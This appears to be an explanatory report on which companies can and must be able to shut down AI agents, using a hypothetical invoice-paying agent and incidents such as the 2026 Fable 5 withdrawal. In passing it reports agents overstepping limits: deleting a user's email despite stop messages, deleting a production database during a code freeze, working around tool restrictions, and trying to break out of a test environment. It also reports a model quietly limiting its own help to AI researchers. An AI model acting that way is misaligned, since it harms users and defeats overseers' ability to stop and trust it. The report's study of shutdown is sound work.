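# Who must be able to shut down an AI agent: the duties of model developers, deployers and cloud operators

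## The companies between a model and a working agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, with little human approval of individual steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, screen job applicants and do their bookkeeping. A malfunctioning agent may keep deleting files, sending messages or moving money until somebody halts it. Usually one company trained the model, another built the agent around it, and a third owns the computers, so each can halt only part of the system. Legislators have barely begun to settle which of these companies must be able to stop their part, and must do so when something goes wrong. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

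In a hypothetical example, Firm B, a software company, builds an invoice-paying agent on a model that Developer A trained. Firm D, a furniture maker with a few hundred suppliers, runs the agent in its accounts department, on servers it rents from Cloud C. The agent opens each invoice that arrives by email, extracts the amount and the payee, checks them against Firm D's purchase orders and sends the payment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists invoice processing, including triggering payment, among the most common uses of agents.

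### Who does what

Developer A, the model developer, trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, and offers it to other companies. Firm B, the agent builder, combines the model with instructions, data and tools. Firm D, the deployer, runs the agent under its own authority. Cloud C is the cloud operator. The user is the clerk at Firm D who gives the agent a batch of invoices.

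Companies often hold several of these roles. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses the example of a scheduling assistant. OpenAI trained the underlying model, GPT-4, and ran the infrastructure that connected it to tools, while an outside developer wrote the interface, the standing instructions and an email template. In their view, the two companies share the role of deployer, and the outside developer may also share the model developer's responsibilities if it trains the model further on its own data. A bank that writes an agent for its own staff is both builder and deployer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes the large cloud operators Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as sellers of suites that combine servers, model deployment and security.

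When different companies fill these roles, the knowledge needed to decide whether to stop an agent is split between them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not what customers will do with them. The businesses that use the agents know what they use them for but may not know how the models can fail.

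The same term can refer to different companies. In EU law, "provider" can mean Developer A or Firm B, because the AI Act has one set of rules for providers of general-purpose models and another for providers of the AI systems that contain them. The European Commission's answer page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, treats an agent as typically both, a system with a general-purpose model inside it. Nannini and colleagues' analysis implies that, for the invoice agent, Developer A has duties as provider of the model, Firm B has other duties as provider of the system, and Firm D has a separate set as deployer. "Deployer" also varies in meaning. Reed and colleagues use it for the company that adapts a model to a purpose, which here is Firm B, and they call Firm D the user. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds the term "upstream provider" for the supplier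 of whichever component failed.

### The parts of an agent and where they run

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, explains that the model at the centre of an agent never runs anything itself. It outputs a structured request, which ordinary software carries out.

The invoice agent might handle an invoice as follows. Firm B's program sends the model instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to look up a purchase order. The program looks it up in Firm D's accounting software, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then returns a request to pay €3,200, which the program passes to the bank. This process continues until the model returns a reply that doesn't request a tool.

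Engineers call the program that runs this loop the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, describes it as the layer that mediates between a model's output and any action outside the model. The harness keeps track of the work from one call to the next, checks permissions and caps the number of rounds. Perez stresses that the harness is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it whatever the model produces.

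The other parts are simpler. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator, lists instructions, which set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language; memory, the stored information that the model can draw on; and tools, through which the agent writes to databases or makes payments. Tools need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service to the program. In the example the parts sit in several places:

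| Part | In the invoice agent | Where it runs or sits | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads invoices, proposes the next step | Developer A's servers | Developer A |
| Instructions | "Match every invoice to an order; ask a person above €10,000" | With the program; they travel to the model in each request | Firm B writes them, Firm D adjusts them |
| Memory | Supplier list, past payments | A database at Cloud C | Firm D |
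| Tools | Email, accounting software, the bank's payment service | Firm D's systems and the bank's | Firm D and the bank |
| Credentials | A key to the bank account; a key to Firm B's account with Developer A | Encrypted storage at Cloud C | Firm D for the bank, Firm B for the model |
| Program that runs the loop | Firm B's software | A server at Cloud C | Firm D, as the server's tenant |

A contract can change the division of roles in this table. Anthropic already runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. It also sells a service in which it runs the loop. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic operates the agent. The customer still chooses whether the agent's code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's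 own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. If Firm B bought such a service from Developer A, Developer A could shut down the program as well as the model.

Without such a service, a model developer sees little of what an agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents to their owners. It starts from the premise that the company hosting the model sees the requests and the account behind them, while outsiders who deal with the agent see its actions but not the account. The bank sees a payment from Firm D and Developer A sees text about an invoice, but neither can connect the two from its own records.

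### Where the model sits

In the example, the model stays on Developer A's servers, and Firm B's program sends it requests through an interface called an API. Every round of the loop passes through those servers, so Developer A can stop supplying new output between steps.

Firm B might prefer a fine-tuned model, one that Developer A trains further on Firm B's past invoices. The result is a derivative, a new model made by copying, modifying or further training an existing one. As long as it runs on Developer A's servers, Developer A can still shut it down, even though both companies have shaped its behaviour. Ownership can be more complicated. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial-compliance agent that combines an outside company's model with the enterprise's own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that alters how the model responds.

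Cloud operators also host other companies' models in their own data centres and sell access to those models. If Firm B bought access that way, its requests would go to Cloud C's machines, and Developer A might need Cloud C's help to refuse them.

In the last arrangement, Developer A has no part in running the agent. Some developers publish a model's parameters, called open weights, for anyone to download and run. If Firm B had built its agent on downloaded weights, Firm D could run both the model and the program on its own hardware, and Developer A would have no connection to cut.

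An agent doesn't have to depend on one model, either. Liu recommends that institutions build their harness so that it can switch between model suppliers, which is sound advice because a supplier may raise its prices, change its terms or retire a product. Some harnesses reroute requests automatically when a supplier fails. But the ability to switch will also keep an agent running when a supplier deliberately cuts it off.

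### What "shutdown" can mean

Suppose the agent starts paying false invoices. A fraudster has copied a real supplier's letterhead and changed the bank account number. The invoices match genuine purchase orders, so the agent pays several an hour. Someone at Firm D notices and wants the agent shut down, which could mean any of four actions.

The narrowest shutdown ends one task: the clerk cancels the current batch, and the agent continues with others. Firm D can also stop its whole agent, which halts all the company's payment runs without affecting Firm B's other clients. Developer A can cut off one customer, but that customer is Firm B, so disabling its account takes the model away from the agents of all Firm B's clients, including those that have never received a false invoice. Finally, Developer A can withdraw the model from everyone.

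No developer would do that over a furniture maker's invoices, but general withdrawals happen. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. As Perez recounts, Anthropic had no means of sorting its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. The order was narrower than the switch. (The "full shutdown" of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was wider again in one respect, since it extended to a model's training.)

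None of these actions recovers money that has already left the account. Halting the model may not even stop the next payment, because the program can still carry out a request it has already received.

### Being able to stop an agent, being allowed to, and having to

Shutdown capability is the technical power to halt a model or an agent. Authority is the right to use that power, even if someone objects. A shutdown duty is a legal or contractual obligation to have the capability or to use it in stated conditions. The June withdrawal shows the difference between capability and authority. Nobody doubted that Anthropic could take its models offline, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about who should decide, and on what evidence.

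Perez tried to measure which element is usually missing. He had two language models from rival laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80 per cent of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle varied with the harm. For informational and economic harms such as deepfakes and fraud, somebody could usually have intervened but had no clear authority, whereas for physical harms and for agents the technical capacity was mostly missing. The figures are rough because they depend on what the press and the public reported and on how two models classified it. They suggest that for agents, a duty to use a switch will often have no effect unless somebody also has a duty to install one.

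A duty can also fall on a party that cannot perform it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software suppliers have in some settings made their customers manage risk, which works badly when the customer lacks practical control. Shavit and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem, in which too many parties have control. In their hypothetical example, an assistant told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have bought the supplies himself, and the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone has a reason to prevent it.

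Every shutdown duty, whoever holds it, assumes that the agent does not prevent its own shutdown, which is a separate engineering problem.

Firm D can stop the false payments most directly, by revoking the agent's key to the bank account or halting the program on its rented server. It can also withdraw the agent's legal authority to act on its behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts under which such a withdrawal would invalidate every credential that stems from that authority, including any that the agent has given to sub-agents, though this helps only if the bank checks that credentials are still valid. Firm B can disable its own software or its key to the model, if its contract with Firm D allows this and someone at Firm B can be reached. Cloud C can switch off the server, but it cannot tell that server from any other, and Firm D or Firm B could restart the program elsewhere.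 Developer A can refuse the agent's next request, but it does not know that the invoices are false, and it would be cutting off Firm B.

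## How a model developer stops agents by cutting access

A model developer can stop someone else's agent only by refusing to answer its requests. This is called access revocation. The developer disables a key, an account or the model itself, so the agent gets no new output. It works only where the developer or a cooperating cloud operator hosts the model.

Every request from Firm B's program carries an API key, a long string of characters that identifies the account to bill. Developer A's server checks the key, the account's standing and the model name before the model produces anything. If a check fails, the program gets an error code instead of a reply. By web convention, 401 means that the server rejects the credential, 403 that the account lacks permission, and 404 that the server can't find what the program asked for, such as a withdrawn model. Depending on how Firm B wrote it, the program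 may then stop and alert someone, retry every few seconds as if the server were busy, or send the same request to another company's model.

### What carries on after the model stops answering

Suppose Developer A disables the key to the model at ten o'clock, while the agent is paying the fraudster's invoices. A minute earlier the model requested a payment of €3,200, and Firm B's program is now passing that request to the bank. The payment still goes through, because neither the program nor the bank needs Developer A for this step. Payments the agent has already scheduled for Friday will also go out. The key to Firm D's bank account remains valid for any program that holds it. The next morning the server at Cloud C starts the agent on schedule, and the program collects the new invoices, then fails at its first call to the model.

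The interruption can also cause a new error. If access is cut after the agent pays an invoice but before the model requests the step that records the payment in Firm D's accounting software, the invoice stays marked as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again when access returns. Developer A cannot put the agent into a safe state, in which it leaves no dangerous or half-finished action behind, because cleanup happens in the harness and in Firm D's own systems.

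If the program switches to another company's model, it will keep paying the fraudster. The agent may have saved the fraudster's account number in its supplier list, so the second model would work from the same bad data. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, running sessions failed while new requests quietly moved to another model, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026).

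### One key or one account

The smallest thing a model developer can disable is an API key. Developers usually do this when they suspect theft, for example because a programmer has published a key by accident or the charges on it have suddenly multiplied. Revoking the key locks out the thief, and the rightful customer can create a new one in about a minute. Because the customer can replace a key so quickly, revocation is a weak measure against the customer itself.

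Firm B decides how many agents share a key. If it has issued a separate key for each client, Developer A can disable the furniture maker's key without interrupting the other clients' payment runs. If all the clients share one key, disabling it cuts them all off from the model. Developer A would also need Firm B to identify the right key, and if Firm B can be reached to do that, it could disable the key itself.

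Closing an account cuts off every agent that relies on it. Developers do this over fraud, unpaid bills, breaches of their terms or a loss of trust in the customer, usually under conditions set in the contract. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, after SpaceX bought it. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the decision to doubt that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, based on earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. OpenAI did not complain about anything Cursor's agents had done. It gave notice on 28 August and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed. In the meantime, it withheld its future models from Cursor.

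Seventy-six days' notice gives programmers time to move their work elsewhere, but it would be useless against an agent that is sending money to a fraudster. A developer that wants to close accounts in an emergency therefore needs a contract that also lets it do so without notice.

The Cursor case also has a gap that matters for safety. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). The same harness then calls the same models on a different customer's account. That is harmless when the dispute is with the company that owns the harness. But if the harness itself were faulty, closing the builder's account would not stop it for users who had supplied their own keys. Firm D could likewise keep running Firm B's program with its own key, if the program accepts one.

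### What a developer can see

Each request includes the whole conversation so far, so anyone who read the traffic on Developer A's servers would soon understand that an agent was paying invoices.

They would learn much less about what happened outside the conversation. Developer A knows that the model requested a payment, but it learns whether the bank paid only if the program reports the result in a later request. It can't see whether a person at Firm D checked the supplier's new account number by telephone. Firm B holds the account with Developer A, and the text may not mention Firm D. The traffic also doesn't reliably show what depends on the agent. A sudden stop might delay a few payments to timber merchants or interrupt a hospital's orders for medicines, and the requests in the two cases could look much alike.

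Contracts can further limit what a model developer sees. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot service gives programmers a choice of models, runs most of Anthropic's Claude models under "zero data retention", so Anthropic doesn't keep the prompts and outputs. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic insisted on keeping them for up to 30 days to detect harmful use, and a company's administrator had to accept this before its staff could use the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the policy carries "real costs for us with customers" but lets the company study and counter jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards. Without stored traffic, a developer can judge each request as it arrives but can't review a customer's requests over a fortnight to spot several that look harmless separately but are dangerous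 together.

A cloud operator may also stand between the developer and the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 through two services and advertised one of them, Amazon Bedrock, as keeping customers' data within AWS (AWS, 2026). A developer presumably sees less of the agents that use its model through such a service. Customers have good reasons to want this privacy, since their prompts may contain source code or information about their clients. But any rule that requires developers to notice misbehaving agents and cut them off would have to allow for this privacy or override it.

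### Bans for patterns of misuse

Developers mainly use this view to ban accounts whose traffic fits a pattern of abuse. Their own threat reports show how that works and how long it takes.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers split the work into small tasks and told the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the operation's extent, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

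Disabling an account takes moments, but Anthropic needed the ten days to work out which accounts belonged to the campaign. It started only after it noticed suspicious activity, when the attacks were already under way. Similarly, in a case from the company's August 2025 threat report, a criminal had already used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them when Anthropic discovered the operation and banned the accounts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Bans at this scale are routine, but they usually come after some of the harm has been done.

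A banned user gets no further help from the model but keeps any stolen passwords, any access to a victim's network and any program the model has already written. The user can also open an account under another name or switch to another company's model. Developers therefore also warn victims and each other when they ban a user.

None of this would catch the invoice agent. Developers look for patterns typical of people who misuse a model, but Firm B and Firm D are honest customers whose requests contain ordinary bookkeeping. The crime involves an account number that Developer A cannot check. Developer A would most likely hear of the problem from Firm B, and would then be acting on Firm B's word.

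### Blocking one capability

A developer can also leave every account open and refuse one kind of work. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and outputs while the main model is in use. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong classifiers against dangerous cybersecurity work and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into those it allows, those it monitors and those it blocks.

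Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a blocked request to Fable 5 goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Instead of receiving an error code, an agent can change models in the middle of a task and carry on. This is less disruptive than a refusal and better for most purposes, but an agent tested on one model may behave in ways its builder didn't expect on another.

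Anthropic at first went further with Fable 5. Its documentation said that the model would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its own effectiveness without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company promised to make the limits visible, as Willison (2026) noted on 11 June in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Hidden limits are a particular problem for agents because a program can halt when it receives an error code, but it will act on a deliberately weakened answer as if it were the model's best.

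Classifiers also block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic sets its own to block many requests that are probably harmless, leaving what it calls a safety margin, so that an attacker who slips slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. As a result, the classifiers refuse some ordinary programmers' debugging requests.

The corresponding measure for the invoice agent would be to stop the model from requesting payments, which Developer A could probably do by training a classifier. But the classifier could not tell the fraudster's invoices from real ones any better than the model could, so it would have to block payments for all customers or for none.

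### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest test so far of a model-wide stop began three days after the two models came out. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

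At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required the company, effective immediately, to get a licence before providing either of two models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

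The company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, Outlook Business reported. The outage tracker IsDown (2026) lists Anthropic's public notice of the suspension at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. The models may have gone offline before the notice, but either way the withdrawal took one evening.

Anthropic could not comply without other companies' help, and AWS and GitHub both cooperated promptly. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot the same day.

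The stop applied to two named models but not to Mythos Preview, a closely related earlier version that Anthropic had given to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join the programme but learned on the Friday that it would not get access, according to Outlook Business. Some customers also restricted access themselves. JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong from Anthropic's models, as heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports. Unlike Anthropic, a bank knows where its employees work, so it could restrict access by location without cutting off everyone else.

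Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026), though many accounts date its return to 30 June. Users of Anthropic's own services regained access first, and Anthropic promised to re-enable the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform "as quickly as possible".

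### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

The dispute was over how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models, and all of them, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic has a stake in these findings, but they are specific enough for others to check. The government published no technical case, so the public evidence leans towards Anthropic's account.

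The Commerce Department's letter was based on export control law, which governs which goods and technologies may go abroad, and not on any misbehaviour by an agent. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Applying export controls here meant treating a foreigner's use of a model on an American server as an export. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software, and a bill to give the department that authority was pending in Congress. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular foreign customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls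 Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The government therefore ordered a halt because of who might use the model. It didn't have to show that any agent had done harm, and Anthropic didn't have to look for one that had. The order is a weak precedent for shutdown duties, because officials couldn't use export law to stop a faulty agent unless foreigners or foreign powers were involved.

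### What customers lost

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for trial lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and called the harm existential, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was asking for an urgent injunction, so it had a strong incentive to emphasise the harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models.

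Security teams had a stronger complaint, because some had been using Mythos to find holes in their own systems before attackers did. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes them as saying the ban had taken "the best models away from defenders". In the same article, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction would "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

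Some customers did look elsewhere after the shutdown. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a post by Kilo, which sells a coding agent, reports that MiniMax M3, a Chinese model that customers can run themselves, became the third most popular choice among Kilo's users on one marketplace. Kilo profits when people switch models, and a ranking on one marketplace is weak evidence of a general migration. But it does show that when a developer withdraws a model, customers can move their agents to one whose weights no developer can recall. If a stop is meant to make agents safer, some of these moves work against that purpose.

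### Speed and precision

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the practical effect of the order as a "global kill switch". The episode in June 2026 showed that a developer can cut off access to a frontier model worldwide in an evening, including for customers who reach it through other companies' clouds. This counts against the argument that developers can't reasonably have a shutdown duty because shutdown is technically impossible.

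The conditions were favourable, though. Anthropic or its willing partners hosted the model, and Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with. Few businesses could have come to depend on the model in three days, and most could return to the previous one. Withdrawing a model that had run payrolls and hospital rotas for a year would be more disruptive. The speed of the withdrawal also doesn't show that it was clean, because the sessions that failed that evening stopped at whatever point they had reached.

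Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the shutdown was disproportionate, because it cut off every downstream customer in mid-deployment for 18 days on the basis of a private report that no independent body had validated. He wants Congress to create a review agency with a graded set of remedies. The agency might require a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, or restricted access and fuller logs for a moderate risk. It would issue an emergency order only for an acute threat to national security. It would have 72 hours to make a first judgment and 30 days to issue a written decision.

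The outcome supports him, because blocking one capability turned out to be enough. Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also raises more false alarms in routine programming, and the government lifted the controls. But the new classifier didn't exist on 12 June. If the government had been right about the danger, someone would still have had to choose between leaving the model up and taking it down while the engineers worked. A model-wide stop is a reasonable stopgap for a severe flaw that every copy shares.

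With better records of who their users are, developers could sometimes cut off fewer people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to assess whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans. But developers or their customers would have to collect identity documents from many people who use the models only for routine tasks.

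Even that would not help Firm D, whose clerks may all be citizens of the right country. The problem there is one wrong account number in one company's supplier list. To separate Firm D's agent from the thousands of others on the same model, Developer A would need to know which requests come from Firm D, that the payments are false, and whom to call before cutting off access. Firm B can identify the requests if it gives each client a separate key and tells Developer A which key belongs to which client. Firm D has to supply the other two pieces of information.

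## How a deployer stops an agent it runs

Unlike Developer A, Firm D knows that the invoices are false, and it can act on the agent directly. Its controls range from cancelling one batch of invoices to switching off every agent in the company, but each leaves something running.

### Cancelling a task

When the clerk presses a cancel button, the harness records that the batch is cancelled, checks that record before its next step, and ends the loop. Any payment order already sent will probably still go through. Other batches continue, and the fraudster's account number stays in the supplier list, so the agent may pay the next false invoice.

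Typing "stop" into a chat window is less reliable because the message goes to the model as more text. The program may hold it until the current run of steps has finished, and the model may not act on it.

In February 2026, a personal agent called OpenClaw started deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. She had connected the agent, which ran on her Mac mini, to her email and told it to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she said that the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, when the program shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. One of its commands was labelled "nuclear option" and was meant to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

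Yue repeatedly messaged the agent from her phone, but it kept deleting. The deletions ended only when she ran to the computer and "killed all the processes on the host", as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her. She had every right to stop the agent and knew something was wrong while it was still happening, but she had no way to stop the program itself from her phone.

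### Stopping the program and its sub-agents

Firm D can halt every batch at once by ending the whole program with one command on its server, as long as someone with the right login is available.

Ending an agent's program may not stop everything it has started. Many agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own loop and tools. Firm B's program might start one for each large supplier. A sub-agent on another server may keep running after the parent program ends, with its own connection to the model and its own copy of the bank key. To find every running sub-agent, Firm D needs a list that the harness has kept from the beginning.

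Ordinary server software can also undo the stop. Companies often use a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they crash. If an engineer kills the agent directly instead of telling the supervisor to stop it, the supervisor may restart it a few seconds later. If the invoices are in a queue, another copy of the agent may pick up the unfinished batch.

Schedules can also remain active after an agent is stopped. When Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, gained scheduled tasks, Willison (2026) noted that it skips a task if the desktop app is closed, then runs it automatically when the user reopens the app. Someone who closed the app to prevent a harmful task could trigger it by reopening the app to see what had happened. Firm D therefore has to suspend the schedule and the queue as well, then check that nothing is still calling the model or the bank.

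### Withdrawing credentials

If Firm D revokes the agent's key at the bank, no program, including a forgotten sub-agent, can use that key to order new payments. The bank enforces the block, so it works even if the agent's own software is faulty.

After Firm D revokes the agent's bank key, the agent keeps running. It can still approve invoices and email suppliers to tell them that their money is on its way. Firm D must cancel Friday's scheduled payments separately. Some services exchange a permanent key for temporary ones that last perhaps an hour, and a program may be able to keep using its temporary key until it expires, even after the permanent key is revoked. If the payroll software shares the agent's bank key, revoking that key also stops employees' wages. Firm D can avoid this by giving each agent its own key.

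Revoking a key doesn't erase what the agent has already copied. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) describes complaints from early testers of Instinct, a personal assistant that can read and send email. One tester's messages kept appearing in the assistant hours after the tester revoked its access to the inbox. This is a critical blog's account of a few users' experiences, but any agent that stores copies of what it reads could have the same problem.

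### Blocking tools or the network

Firm D can also remove the payment tool and leave the others in place. The agent goes on matching invoices to purchase orders, and a clerk makes the payments by hand. When only one function is faulty, this preserves as much of the agent's useful work as possible.

An agent that loses a tool but still has a task to finish may find another way to do it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, gives examples. Claude models used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages for them. They also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in the report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. An invoice agent that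 has lost its payment tool but can still send email might ask a colleague to make the transfer. Firm D should therefore cancel the payment task, or change the instructions, when it removes the tool.

Software can combine these steps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the model from trying again by another route.

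A firewall rule can block all of the server's outside connections at once. The invoice agent's loop then fails at the next step, because its model runs on Developer A's servers. An agent whose model runs on the same machine could keep working with any files it can reach there. Cutting the network can also interrupt a payment halfway and disconnect the monitoring that would show what the agent had been doing.

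### Disabling every agent

Switching off the whole fleet makes sense when the fault lies in something the agents share, such as the supplier list or a bad update to the harness. Otherwise Firm D needlessly loses the agents that answer customers and order timber, and staff must do that work by hand. Even this switch may miss an agent that an employee has set up privately with a company login.

People also hesitate to use a switch that stops many things at once. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire account. The company argues that operators are slow to use an emergency stop when the warning is ambiguous, and that small incidents grow while they wait. The argument serves MuleSoft's commercial interest, but it is reasonable. The clerk who first suspects a false invoice will act sooner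 if a mistake would delay one batch than if it would shut down the company's customer service.

### Reaching a safe state

Stopping an agent quickly and stopping it safely are different tasks. The EU AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, call for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Whether the invoice agent's state is safe depends on how far along a payment is when the agent stops.

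Each payment has four steps. The model approves the invoice, and the program marks it as approved in the accounting software. The program then sends an order to the bank, the bank replies with a reference number, and the program marks the invoice as paid.

Suppose Firm D halts the agent after the first step. No money has moved, but the false invoice is still marked as approved. If Firm D restarts the agent, or if another program pays all approved invoices overnight, the fraudster gets the money. Somebody has to put the approved invoices on hold and check the account numbers against a source the agent hasn't altered, for example by phoning the suppliers on numbers from old contracts.

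If the halt comes one step later, the program has sent the order but not recorded the bank's reply, so Firm D can't tell from its records whether the bank received it. Repeating the order risks paying twice, as cutting model access does, and doing nothing may leave a genuine supplier unpaid. Programmers usually give each order a unique number so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore a repeat. That works only if the bank supports such numbers and the program saved this one before sending the order. Otherwise someone must check the bank's records.

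A program designed to stop safely records each action before taking it and again after completing it. When it halts, it can give a named person a list of unfinished items. Firm B has to build this in, because Firm D can't add it in the middle of an emergency. Even if the deployer controls the shutdown, the agent builder largely determines what state the agent is in afterward.

Firm D must also choose between a soft stop, which lets the program finish and record the current payment, and a hard stop, which cuts it off immediately. A soft stop is tidier and suits routine maintenance, but during the fraud it could let the program send another €3,200 to the fraudster. MuleSoft advises its customers to decide in advance what each kind of stop means for every critical agent, and to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in live use. This is good advice even for firms that don't use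 its product, because a clerk who has just discovered a fraud would find it hard to work out the difference between the two stops.

### What a rollback can restore

A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved copy and can undo a great deal of damage, as Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, found in July 2025. He was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

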